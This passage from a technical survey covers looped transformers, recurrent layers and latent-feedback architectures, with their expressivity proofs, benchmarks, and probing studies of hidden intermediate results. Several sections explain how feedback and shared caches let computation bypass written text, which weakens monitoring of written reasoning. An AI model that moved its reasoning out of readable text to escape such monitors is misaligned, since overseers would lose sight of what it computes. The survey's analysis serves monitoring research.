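With the last-loop-only policy, each new token adds nine loops to the path, since its first loop can continue from an entry that the tenth loop stored. Written text adds ten loops per token, so a chain of computation through the cache could be almost as long as one through a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues' premise that results can return to early layers only through text therefore does not hold for such a model. Estimates of opaque serial depth that multiply layers by loops and ignore the cache do not hold for it either.

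Mixture-of-Loops has the lowest loop count in the table but a path ten times as long as that of a ten-loop model with separate caches. The cache policy can also change after training. Huginn was trained without reused slots, and Geiping and colleagues added them later without changing any weights, so the same published model can have a bounded or an unbounded path depending on the program that runs it.

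## Architectures that pass hidden states from one token to the next

Sharing a cache between loops links late results to early layers, mostly as a side effect of saving memory. Other designs deliberately link the hidden states of neighbouring tokens. In state-space and linear-attention layers, which some large models already use, this link stays within one layer. Latent feedback passes the hidden state from a late layer at one position to an early layer at the next, a connection that standard transformers lack. Published models with latent feedback are still small.

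### Recurrence inside one layer

An attention block looks up the keys and values of every earlier position. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size state, updates it at each token and passes it to the same layer at the next position. In the grid of positions and layers, this adds arrows that point straight to the right.

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba use the update

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

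where $x_i$ is the layer's input at position $i$ and $h_i$ is the state. The matrix $A_i$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and $B_i$ determines what it adds. S4 uses the same two matrices at every position. Mamba computes them from the current input, so it can preserve the state at one word and mostly erase it at another. But Mamba's $A_i$ is diagonal, which means that it multiplies each entry of the state by a separate factor and never mixes the entries.

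In linear attention the state is a matrix $S$ that works like a lookup table. DeltaNet, a well-known version, updates it with

$$S_i = (I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top)\, S_{i-1} + \beta_i k_i v_i^\top$$

where $k_i$ is a key of length 1, $v_i$ is a value, and $\beta_i$ sets the strength of the update. A query $q$ retrieves $q^\top S$. If $\beta_i$ is 1, the first term erases whatever the table held under the key $k_i$, and the second term stores $v_i$ there. When a story moves a coin from a drawer to a bag, the layer can replace "drawer" with "bag" under the key for the coin.

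Kimi K3 uses linear attention in most of its layers. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites RWKV-7, whose update resembles DeltaNet's, as another recent large-scale example. Wang and colleagues point out that applications of Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, a later variant of DeltaNet, combine these layers with ordinary attention, which can make up for what a linear update can't compute.

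### Why a linear update adds little depth

A program can merge linear updates before computing the state they apply to. Suppose the first token turns $h$ into $2h + 1$, and the second multiplies the result by 3 and subtracts 2. Together they turn $h$ into $3(2h + 1) - 2 = 6h + 1$, which is again one multiplication and one addition. The program can therefore merge the updates in a tree, as with the swaps, so the longest path through 1,000 updates has ten levels instead of 1,000 steps. This method, called a scan, keeps training parallel.

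Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function at every update, for example

$$h_i = \max(0,\ A h_{i-1} + B x_i)$$

and such steps don't merge into a short formula. Consider three updates that turn $h$ into $|h - 4|$, then subtract 2 and take the absolute value, then subtract 1 and take the absolute value again. A graph of the result against the starting value has one kink after the first update, three after the second and seven after the third. Twenty updates of this sort can produce more than a million kinks. In general, the program has no better option than to carry out the steps in order.

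Merrill, Jiang and colleagues measured this difference with circuits whose gates have at most two inputs. Even a transformer needs a circuit depth that grows with $\log n$. Linear recurrent layers need more, about three times as much for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. Nonlinear recurrent networks with logarithmic precision probably need a depth of about $(\log n)^2$, or roughly 400 levels instead of 20 for a million tokens. With higher precision, they can solve P-complete problems, so there is probably no efficient way to parallelize them. These lower bounds depend on unproved conjectures, such as the claim that transformers can't track swaps.

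### What "The Illusion of State" proved

State-space models carry a state along the text. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that two such models, S4 and Mamba, can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass if they have a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Transformers have the same limit. It had seemed plausible that carrying a state would let state-space models track changing situations better than transformers. An earlier result suggesting that state-space models could imitate any recurrent network assumed an unlimited number of layers.

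The proof writes out the state as a sum over all earlier inputs:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \left(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

Multiplying the matrices is the difficult part. In S4 all the matrices are equal, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba they are diagonal, so the product splits into separate products of numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits, which define the class TC⁰, can compute both. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, neither model can track five balls through arbitrarily many swaps, or follow a chess game in which the text gives only the start and target square of each move.

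Layers that multiply general matrices can get past this limit, because those products are harder to compute. Swapping two places is a matrix operation, so a layer that can choose any matrix $A_i$ from the current input can track the balls. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal built a version of S4 with such a layer. They measured how many layers it and other models needed to exceed 90% accuracy on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Their model and an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network needed one layer at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer. The same pattern appeared on a related task that is in TC⁰, so the results also reflect how hard the methods are to learn.

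The proof doesn't cover DeltaNet. If $k = (1, -1, 0, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 2$, the matrix $I - 2kk^\top$ swaps the first two entries of a vector and leaves the other three alone. A DeltaNet layer can therefore apply one swap per token if $\beta$ can go up to 2. The update multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1 - \beta$, so it can reverse a sign only when $\beta$ is above 1. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues report that a fixed-precision DeltaNet can't solve Parity when $\beta$ stays below 1 but can when it ranges up to 2. Mamba's factors are never negative, as Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn note in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, so it can't reverse a sign this way either.

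Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve problems at least as hard as any in NC¹, which contains the swap task. In their experiments, DeltaNet-type layers learned to multiply long sequences of matrices, while transformers and Mamba didn't. Only nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

Even with these stronger linear layers, each layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next token, so a result from layer 30 still can't reach layer 5 at that token.

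### Early designs with latent feedback

When a late layer's hidden state feeds back into an early layer, it passes through all the attention and feed-forward blocks in between at each token. The update is therefore nonlinear, so a parallel scan can't combine its steps. This isn't a problem during generation, but during training and when reading a prompt, the program must either process the tokens in order or substitute something for the states it hasn't computed yet.

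In the Feedback Transformer (2020), every layer reads a mixture of all the layers' earlier states. The model processed tokens in order, so it trained about three times more slowly.

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, processes tokens sequentially only during the reasoning between the question and the answer. There, the model uses its last hidden state, instead of a token's embedding, as the input at the next position. These inputs are called continuous thoughts. In the four-layer model that could compute e but not f, the last hidden state would carry e to the next position, where layer 1 could start computing f. Training starts from written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with continuous thoughts. The thoughts have no targets of their own, so the model learns them through the loss on the text that follows. It still has to compute them one after another, because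 each one is the input to the next.

Tang and Lu instead added feedback to existing models. Turbo Connection links several upper layers to several lower ones, with 15 to 45 links in total. Where a link runs from layer $s$ to layer $l$, the hidden state becomes

$$x_i^l = \mathrm{Layer}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}) + \alpha\, D(x_{i-g}^{s})$$

where $D$ is a learned matrix that starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the link. With $g = 1$, the link comes from the previous token. A larger $g$ lets the program process $g$ tokens together, but it also divides the length of the path by $g$.

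With groups of four, a training step on Parity required about 39 sequential runs and took 4.9 times as long as a step for the ordinary model. The slowdown was smaller than 39-fold because the program still processed many examples at once. With groups of 16, a step took only 1.36 times as long. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, without and with the links, for groups of four. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

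| Model | Parity | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 92.9% → 100% | 38.2% → 42.7% | 7.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.8% → 100% | 36.1% → 45.8% | 15.9% → 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 100% | 48.3% → 51.9% | 23.9% → 24.8% |

The gains are largest on Parity, where a model with feedback can update a running answer at every digit. In a separate test, an 8B model trained on at most ten digits made no errors on up to 30. But Parity is in TC⁰, so the ordinary models may have failed to learn a method that their layers could carry out. On school maths problems, a path many times longer raised accuracy by only one to four points.

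Accuracy also depends on the strength of the links. With groups of eight, accuracy on Parity was 99% at $\alpha = 1$ but only 51%, about chance, at $\alpha = 100$. Tang and Lu also tried feeding back a single vector, an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's predictions. This improved results on Parity but not on arithmetic or GSM8K. They concluded that many links are necessary, but they had tested the single vector only in fine-tuning. Two newer designs feed back one vector per token and train with it during pretraining.

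### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang and colleagues keep the sampled token and add the previous position's top hidden state to it. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $h_{i-1}$ is the top hidden state at the position before, the input to layer 1 is

$$e_i \otimes h_{i-1} = W^H h_{i-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_i)$$

Here $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state provides the content, and the token determines how much of each entry to keep. For example, if the transformed hidden state is (2, −1, 4) and the token's gate is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the input is (1.8, −0.5, 0.4).

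Wang and colleagues chose this form because they worried that a model that added the two vectors could learn to ignore the hidden state. A small test showed no sign of this, so a plain sum might also work.

In a standard transformer, layer $l$ can use earlier positions' states only from below layer $l$. With feedback, the set of earlier states within reach becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{feedback}}(i, l) = \{(j, k) : j < i,\ 0 \le k \le L\}$$

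which is the same for every layer. At position 6 in a 32-layer model, layer 1 has all 5 × 33 = 165 earlier states within reach, including the embeddings, if the earlier tokens also went through the feedback link. It receives only one of them directly, the top state at position 5. The others can affect it only through what they contributed to that vector.

**Training in passes.** To avoid processing the text token by token, the training program runs the whole model over it several times:

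$$h_i^{(1)} = f(e_i), \qquad h_i^{(k)} = f\!\left(e_i \otimes h_{i-1}^{(k-1)}\right)$$

where $f$ stands for all the layers, including their attention to earlier positions, and $k$ counts the passes. The first pass is an ordinary forward pass over "My grandma makes the best apple". The program then shifts all the top hidden states one position to the right. In the second pass, "apple" receives the state that the first pass computed at "best", "best" receives the one from "the", and so on. These states are all finished, so the pass runs at every position at once. In a third pass, "apple" receives a state from "best" that already includes feedback from "the". With $k$ passes, information can travel $k - 1$ positions through the feedback link.

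The program adds the first pass's loss to the average loss of the later passes, which keeps the model usable without feedback. It also lets gradients flow back from later passes into earlier ones, so the model learns to compute top-layer hidden states that are useful at the next position. Blocking these gradients saved memory but removed much of the benefit.

During generation, the prompt normally goes through one pass without feedback, and feedback starts with the generated tokens. To prepare the model for this switch, training omits feedback in the later passes for a random number of tokens at the start of each text. It also adds a little noise to the states, because small errors could otherwise grow over hundreds of tokens.

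Each pass takes about as long as an ordinary training step. On eight processors, a step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. Wang and colleagues therefore trained normally for the first 75% of the run and added feedback only after that.

A run of 200 billion tokens first used two passes for its last 25%. The model worked well with two passes but became unstable with more, which is a serious fault because generating 500 tokens applies the feedback link about 500 times. With three passes for the last 3% of the run and two for the 22% before it, the loss stayed flat, and the model remained stable for 1,000 passes in an extended test. This schedule took 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 times the compute of ordinary training.

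Training with the same schedule became unstable at 400 billion tokens. Using four passes in the last stage fixed this. Using three passes for the entire last quarter also worked, and brought total compute to 1.5 times that of single-pass training. Wang and colleagues don't know exactly why three passes are usually enough, and describe the schedule as a heuristic.

They trained 1-billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens. The table shows results for the 400-billion-token model trained with the schedule that uses more compute, after instruction tuning. The HumanEval and MBPP coding scores are the percentage of problems solved within three attempts.

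| Test | Standard, 400B tokens | Standard, 1T tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

Switching feedback on improved all four scores with the same weights and almost the same amount of computation to run the model. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, since HumanEval has 164 problems and MATH-500 has 500. The feedback model also compares well with the trillion-token model, because its pretraining used about as much computation as an ordinary run of 600 billion tokens. However, the two runs used different batch sizes, and feedback did not consistently improve MATH-500 scores before instruction tuning.

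With feedback, the base model often wrote shorter solutions when the prompt contained no worked examples. This fits the idea that it kept some intermediate results in the hidden state instead of writing them out. The effect was weaker with worked examples in the prompt and after instruction tuning, perhaps because both led the model to imitate fully written solutions.

### More bandwidth, but no longer a path

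Wang and colleagues stress that feedback doesn't increase the order of the total serial depth during generation. In a standard model with $L$ layers, the sampled tokens already give a reply of $T$ tokens a path of about $TL$ layer steps. With feedback, a whole hidden state takes the same route as the token, so the path can carry far more information. Computation that isn't written out also gets a longer path, because it no longer has to pass through the text.

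Prompt tokens provide no such path. A second pass over the prompt doubles the depth available for processing it. Turbo Connection feeds states back between groups of prompt tokens, so its path grows with the prompt's length.

As with Mixture-of-Loops, the model seems to benefit from a step or two of feedback and make little use of the much longer path through the feedback link. Wang and colleagues took four MATH-500 solutions that the model had generated with feedback, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the KV cache from the text alone. Three parallel passes reproduced the generated tokens' keys and values with an error of about 1.2%, and the most probable next token matched at 99.88% of positions. Three passes carry information only two positions through the link, so they shouldn't have reproduced the model's states this closely if it had been building up long chains of unwritten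 results over hundreds of tokens.

Several other designs from 2026 use similar training. T²MLR and Recirculation, for example, feed a late middle layer into an early middle layer instead of using the top and bottom of the stack. Wang and colleagues see no clear reason to expect one of these choices to work best, and lacked the resources to compare them at scale.

### Feedback states from a teacher

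Tirosh and colleagues avoid repeated passes for most of training. Their Latent Information Feedback Transformer (LIFT) feeds back the model's predictions instead of its hidden state. It keeps the 1,024 tokens with the highest scores and turns those scores into probabilities:

$$s_{i+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\mathrm{top}_k(o_i) / \tau\right)$$

where $o_i$ holds the scores at position $i$, $k$ is 1,024, and $\tau = 1.5$ makes the probabilities somewhat more even. The model averages the embeddings of these tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and a small network combines the average with the embedding of the sampled token. After "the best apple", the next column would receive the token "pie" together with the information that "cake" had been a possible alternative.

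Next-token probabilities have the same meaning in any model with the same vocabulary, so another model can supply them during training. An existing language model, the teacher, reads the training text and computes its predictions at all positions in parallel. The new model receives these predictions as its feedback inputs, so it doesn't have to compute its own first. It learns to predict the next token, and also to match the teacher's probabilities because it will later have to produce the feedback itself. In the last 10% of training, the model's own predictions from one or two extra passes replace the teacher's.

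Tirosh and colleagues showed that this training can teach a model to carry a state. They trained two-layer models on sequences of up to 16 rearrangements of five objects. The ordinary transformer solved sequences of only up to six, even with eight times as much training. A LIFT model with this transformer as its teacher solved sequences of up to 12, where the teacher was at chance, but it failed on sequences longer than those in its training. A LIFT model whose teacher was a recurrent model trained token by token solved 96% of sequences of length 32 and 65% of length 64. The feedback link can support a long computation, but how far a model learns to use it depends on the states it trains with.

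The gains on ordinary text are modest. The table gives results for models with 1 billion parameters. Lower is better for perplexity and for the arithmetic score, which measures how many bits the model uses to encode the right answer.

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity | Arithmetic | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 107B | 18.81 | 1.99 | 52.5% |
| LIFT without feedback | 107B | 19.62 | 2.05 | 51.2% |
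| Standard, same tokens | 107B | 19.79 | 2.03 | 50.5% |
| Standard, same compute | 152B | 19.17 | 2.07 | 51.6% |
| Standard, learning to match the teacher | 107B | 19.40 | 1.95 | 52.0% |

LIFT had the best perplexity and multiple-choice score. But the last model, which had the same teacher and no feedback, did slightly better on arithmetic, so part of LIFT's advantage over an ordinary model comes from the teacher. The equal-compute comparison includes the compute used to run the teacher over the text but not the compute used to train it, and the teacher was trained on twice as many tokens as LIFT.

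Tirosh and colleagues also compared LIFT with multi-pass training in models with 135 million parameters. They wrote their own version of the full-bandwidth method because the original code wasn't yet available. At equal compute, the standard transformer had a perplexity of 18.02, LIFT 18.04, the multi-pass model 18.58 and T²MLR 19.92. All three feedback models did better than the standard transformer on arithmetic, although T²MLR's lead was within the noise.

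This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results, in which feedback seemed to be worth the extra resources needed for training. Their models were about seven times larger and trained on far more text, and feedback may help more at that scale. The reimplementation may also differ from the original. Neither group has tested a model large enough to settle the question for current systems.

Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, returns to exact sequential training for half of the model. A 48-layer encoder processes known text in parallel, then a 48-layer decoder processes it one token at a time, passing its final hidden state from each token to the next. After $t$ tokens, the path through the decoder is $48t$ layers long. Zhang writes that neither the gains in reasoning nor the efficiency on real hardware has been established yet.

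### Reasoning in hidden states above a billion parameters

Methods derived from Coconut matched written reasoning in small models but fell behind it in larger ones. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) compared these approaches on GSM8K in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, after training on 385,000 school maths problems. The best earlier method in their main comparison combines CODI and SIM-CoT. It produces continuous thoughts one at a time and trains them to match written steps. The last column gives results for their own design, LOTUS.

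| Model | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | CODI + SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

Fan, Svete and Lee blame two features of the earlier methods. These methods still produce thoughts one at a time, which is the slow part of written reasoning, and the thoughts often have no clear training target, whereas every written token has one.

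LOTUS combines filler tokens with loops. After the question come six blocks of 25 latent positions, and the model runs over all 150 of them together:

$$h^{(r)} = f\!\left(E + h^{(r-1)}\right)$$

where $E$ holds learned starting vectors, $h^{(r)}$ holds the top hidden states after loop $r$, and $f$ is the whole model, which can also attend to the question. After six loops, training requires each position to predict one particular token of a written solution. In a problem that needs (4 + 17) × 2, the first block would have to spell out "4 + 17 = 21" and the second "21 × 2 = 42". When the model is in use, nobody decodes these positions. The model writes its answer directly from the hidden states.

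LOTUS took 133 milliseconds to run six loops over 150 positions, while written reasoning took 339. When the training solutions used full sentences instead of short equations, LOTUS scored 68.1%, compared with 68.4% for written reasoning, and took about a seventh of the time.

Accuracy depended on the number of loops, the training targets, and the number of latent positions per step. A version trained with two loops scored 14.6%, far below the model that answered immediately. With six loops but no written steps as targets, accuracy was 63.3%. Using one latent position per step instead of 25 gave 49.7%. So the model needed enough loops to work through the problem and enough latent positions to hold each step.

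The result applies to a narrow kind of problem. Nearly all GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, and LOTUS has a block for each step. LOTUS also needs written solutions for training, so it learns to perform a known style of reasoning internally instead of finding a new one. A model that writes out its reasoning can continue for thousands of tokens when a problem turns out to be hard, but LOTUS has a fixed number of loops, and running a seventh slightly lowered its accuracy.

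### Arguments for and against adopting feedback

For a developer, the best argument for latent feedback is that it adds little overhead after training. In Wang and colleagues' test, it slowed generation by 2.3% and left the KV cache the same size. It may also help when good training text is scarce, because it uses extra computation to get more out of the same tokens. Since the extra passes come late in training, a developer could in principle add latent feedback to an ordinary model that is already partly trained. Wang and colleagues argue that making a model larger is no substitute, because its lower layers still can't use the results of its deeper layers.

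Feedback makes reinforcement learning harder in practice. Developers often generate solutions with one version of a model and then calculate how probable each token is under a newer version. An ordinary transformer can do this for a whole solution in one parallel pass. With feedback, the newer version has to compute its own hidden states in order, so a 10,000-token solution needs 10,000 sequential steps. Wang and colleagues found that a few parallel passes approximate the probabilities well, but they haven't tried this in reinforcement learning. Their design also doesn't work with multi-token prediction, which speeds up generation by producing several tokens per step, because each token needs the previous token's hidden state.

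The benefits at large scale are also uncertain. The full-bandwidth and LIFT experiments stop at 1 billion parameters, and a schedule that was stable at 200 billion tokens failed at 400 billion. A developer planning an expensive training run would have to weigh that risk against an improvement of a few points.

Latent feedback also weakens the safety case for monitoring written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on long computations having to pass through text, and latent feedback gives them another route. The evidence that current feedback models use only a few steps of it is somewhat reassuring, but reinforcement learning on hard problems could reward longer hidden chains. Shorter written solutions save developers money but would also leave a monitor with less to read. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes monitoring harder and suggest developing tools that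 read the hidden states directly.

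## Where looped and feedback models hold intermediate results

Tools for monitoring unwritten reasoning would have to read a model's hidden states, and could find only what the model keeps there. Most of the evidence about what models keep there comes from looped models. In small models trained on artificial tasks, researchers know every correct intermediate step and can look for it. They rarely know the correct steps for ordinary text, so findings on pretrained language models such as Huginn and Ouro are less clear.

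### Looking up a second fact in the same layers

A looped model that identifies John Lennon only in its upper layers can still look up his marriage in its lower layers on the next loop.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* by training small models from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data also included about 274,000 two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts appeared in none of them. The hardest test used two-hop questions that combined only these facts. A four-layer model failed completely when it ran its layers once. With two loops it learned to answer the questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four loops after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as the two-loop model, never learned to answer them.

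The logit lens showed the intermediate entity in both kinds of model, but in the eight-layer model it became readable only around layer 7, too late for a second lookup. Kohli and colleagues then corrupted the first half of the question and restored the original hidden state at one layer. In the looped model, restoring it at any layer of the first loop helped recover the right final answer, so the second lookup depended on the stored result.

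The looped models could also follow longer chains than those they were trained on. A model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 16 facts solved chains of up to 24 when it ran more loops, although too many loops made its answers less certain. In an earlier version of the task, models appeared to solve chains of 80 facts. Swapping hidden states between questions showed that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations, so Kohli and colleagues redesigned the task to remove this shortcut.

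*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with two separate groups of 500 entities and 5,000 facts about each group. Its two-loop model learned all the facts, but every two-hop question in training was about the first group. The model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first group and only 8.3% about the second. Yet after the first loop, the output matrix gave the correct intermediate entity a probability of almost 1 in both groups.

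The second lookup failed because of the form of the stored result. When the model learned "Bob's wife is Carol" as a single fact, its layers received the embedding of "Bob". In the second loop they received a hidden state that decoded to "Bob" but pointed in a rather different direction. Its cosine similarity to the embedding was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction. Fu and colleagues mixed the two vectors, without any further training:

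$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,e_b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the position of the intermediate result after loop 1, and $e_b$ is the normalized embedding of the entity it decodes to. Accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and to nearly 100% with $\alpha$ around 0.5. A result can therefore be easy for researchers to read but stored in a form the next loop can't use well.

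The DiscoLoop architecture makes a similar correction at every position between loops by adding an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the probability that the output matrix gives each token. This made accuracy on the artificial task nearly perfect for both groups. In language models with 440 million parameters, it raised the average score on seven benchmarks only from 49.3 to 50.5.

### How far each loop advances a chain

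In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) put all the information in the prompt instead of the weights. Each prompt lists the links of a 16-node ring in random order, and the model must name the node a given number of steps from a starting node. The researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the hidden state just before the answer to identify each node on the route.

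In a model that ran four layers eight times, the nodes on an eight-step route became decodable in order, about one per loop. A model with 16 loops of two layers also took about one step per loop in two of three training runs, and finished by loop 12. A model with four loops of eight layers took several steps per loop. The number of steps per loop therefore varies, so counting loops doesn't show how many steps a model has taken.

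To test whether the model used these states, the researchers gave it two questions about the same ring with different starting nodes and, between loops, copied the hidden states from the processing of one question into that of the other. The model then finished the copied route and gave that route's answer. In two training runs this worked every time from the second loop on, and in a third from the sixth. Copying states between different rings gave the expected combination of the two routes in only one of five training runs, so the state may contain more than the current node.

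Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a 30-million-parameter model with Kohli and colleagues' recipe and recorded the loop in which the correct answer first ranked top. The median was loop 1 for one-hop questions and loop 4 for ten-hop questions. The answer appeared abruptly, with its lead over the next candidate typically growing by about 6 to 8 points in raw score in a single loop. The intermediate entities never became readable through the output matrix. Lam-Muir didn't test whether changing the states in that loop would change the model's answer.

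The hidden state may contain an intermediate result that can't be read with the output matrix. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, every step of a four-step route could be read with probes in most training runs, but every step of the longer routes could be read with the output matrix in only one run for each loop count. Training also affects how readable intermediate results are, since the one in Fu and colleagues' two-hop model was perfectly readable.

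### Intermediate results in Huginn and Ouro

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for an unwritten chain of thought in Huginn. They gave it problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and made it answer immediately, with 16 loops. They selected 67 problems that it solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If the model worked step by step, 6 should become readable before 7, but both digits rose quickly in the ranking during the first few loops, with the final result mostly ahead. Their order reversed around the sixth loop in most examples. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues didn't alter any hidden states to test this.

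Extra loops also did little for harder problems. On GSM8K without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32. With written reasoning it was 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found clearer intermediate results in questions about facts. To complete "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", a model has to identify Italy. In the larger Ouro model, words such as "boots" and "footwear" appeared in the middle layers of loop 1. "Italy" appeared in loop 2 and remained readable through loop 4. For an easier question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first by the end of loop 1. The answer to 47 + 38 did not settle in the middle layers until loop 4.

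Ouro doesn't seem to carry "Italy" from loop to loop in the same form. Its training rewards a good next-token prediction after every loop, so the state at the end of a loop resembles one, and the next loop rebuilds the concept. A linear map from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3 lost "Italy", although both places contained it. To change a concept, Wang and Reid had to repeat the change in every remaining loop, because each loop tended to restore the original. This fits the finding in Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), *Loop as a Bridge*, that Ouro could name a concept they added to its hidden states mainly when they added it in the last loop.

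When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the answer became readable in its state by loop 2 or 3 and stayed readable until loop 16. Preserving the answer depended on the encoded prompt, which Huginn receives again in every loop. When Wang and Reid cut off this input at loop 8, the answer's rank fell from around 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to chance level.

They also replaced the encoded prompt partway through with one that differed in a single word. The model switched to the new question's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last four of the 16 loops received the new prompt. Four loops were enough to work out these answers from scratch, so the answers can't have depended on a long chain of steps built up over all 16 loops. The tests used only three pairs of simple questions, but they help explain why Huginn gained so little from running longer.

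Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Huginn's random loop counts and truncated backpropagation may also have contributed to the difference between Huginn and their own models. Another possible reason is that Huginn learned from general text, which doesn't provide a correct intermediate result at every step or practice at every chain length. They don't claim that an orderly sequence of steps would form without such results and practice.

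### Answers that settle early

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight pretrained models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. They counted a token as decided at the first loop after which the model's most probable token no longer changed. They also measured how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt. LoopUS and Rec-OLMo are looped versions of ordinary models, and the Thinking models are Ouro models trained further in reasoning.

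| Models | Loops run | Answer tokens decided in loop 1 | Accuracy on prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B and 2.6B | 6 | 76–89% | best at loop 3 or 4, then worse |
| Ouro-Thinking 1.4B and 2.6B | 6 | 76–89% | usually best at loop 1 or 2 |
| Parcae 1.3B, Rec-OLMo | 8 and 16 | 76–89% | small early gains, then flat |
| LoopUS 1.7B | 20 | 33% (96% by loop 2) | flat after one more loop |
| Huginn 3.5B | 16 | 33% (90% by loops 8–11) | most gains by loops 8–10, then flat |

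The top token switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. This seems to conflict with the results from Ouro and Lam-Muir's model, which both answered harder questions later. But those tests required an immediate answer, whereas a written solution can break even a hard problem into mostly easy next tokens.

Even after a token is decided, later loops can still prepare information for later positions, which this measure can't detect. The remaining tokens may also have a disproportionate effect. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) found that Huginn became confident early and then tried to revise its prediction for 10% to 15% of the tokens in its written solutions. Many of these tokens were numbers, arithmetic signs or words such as "So" that begin a new step. Replacing such tokens at random turned 53% of correct GSM8K solutions into wrong ones, compared with 31% for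 other tokens.

Yu and colleagues also lowered the scores of tokens that an early loop had favoured. Without any training, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 33.2% to 36.6% in Huginn and from 78.7% to about 81% in Ouro. Applying the change only to frequently revised tokens gave most of Huginn's gain. The difference between loops therefore contains useful information about likely errors, even when the last loop doesn't fully correct them.

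A looped model's hidden state can keep changing after its answer has settled. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) report that in many looped models, each layer of the repeated block approaches its own fixed state, so successive loops trace the same cycle and repeat the stages of an ordinary forward pass. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied small puzzle solvers whose states oscillate around a solution. Removing the oscillation close to the solution made the state settle sooner without changing the answer, but removing it before the answer was stable reduced accuracy, so some of the oscillation was part of the computation.

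### Whether loops make a model easier to read

Some researchers expect looped models to be easier to interpret than ordinary models of the same depth. Training a looped model to predict the next token after every loop, or after a random number of loops, pushes the states between loops towards a form that the output layers can turn into words. Ordinary training applies this pressure only to the state after the final layer.

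Wang and Reid's measurements partly support this. They applied the output matrix directly to hidden states and checked whether the top word was the token the model wrote next. The two matched at 64% to 71% of positions at the ends of Ouro's loops, but at only 1% to 7% inside the loops. In Huginn, they matched at 15% to 25% of positions throughout the looped layers. In the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model about as deep as Huginn with 16 loops, the match rate never exceeded 9%. Shared weights also help. Lenses fitted to two different Huginn loops were almost identical, so researchers can reuse one.

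Sesodia and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models on the same task. An ordinary 32-layer model failed in all five runs at the looped model's learning rate, but solved the task in four of five at a lower one. On a four-step route, the intermediate nodes in one such model all became readable in quick succession between layers 26 and 30. In the looped model, they became readable gradually. The same happened in an ordinary model trained to make predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24, so looping isn't the only way to make intermediate results readable gradually.

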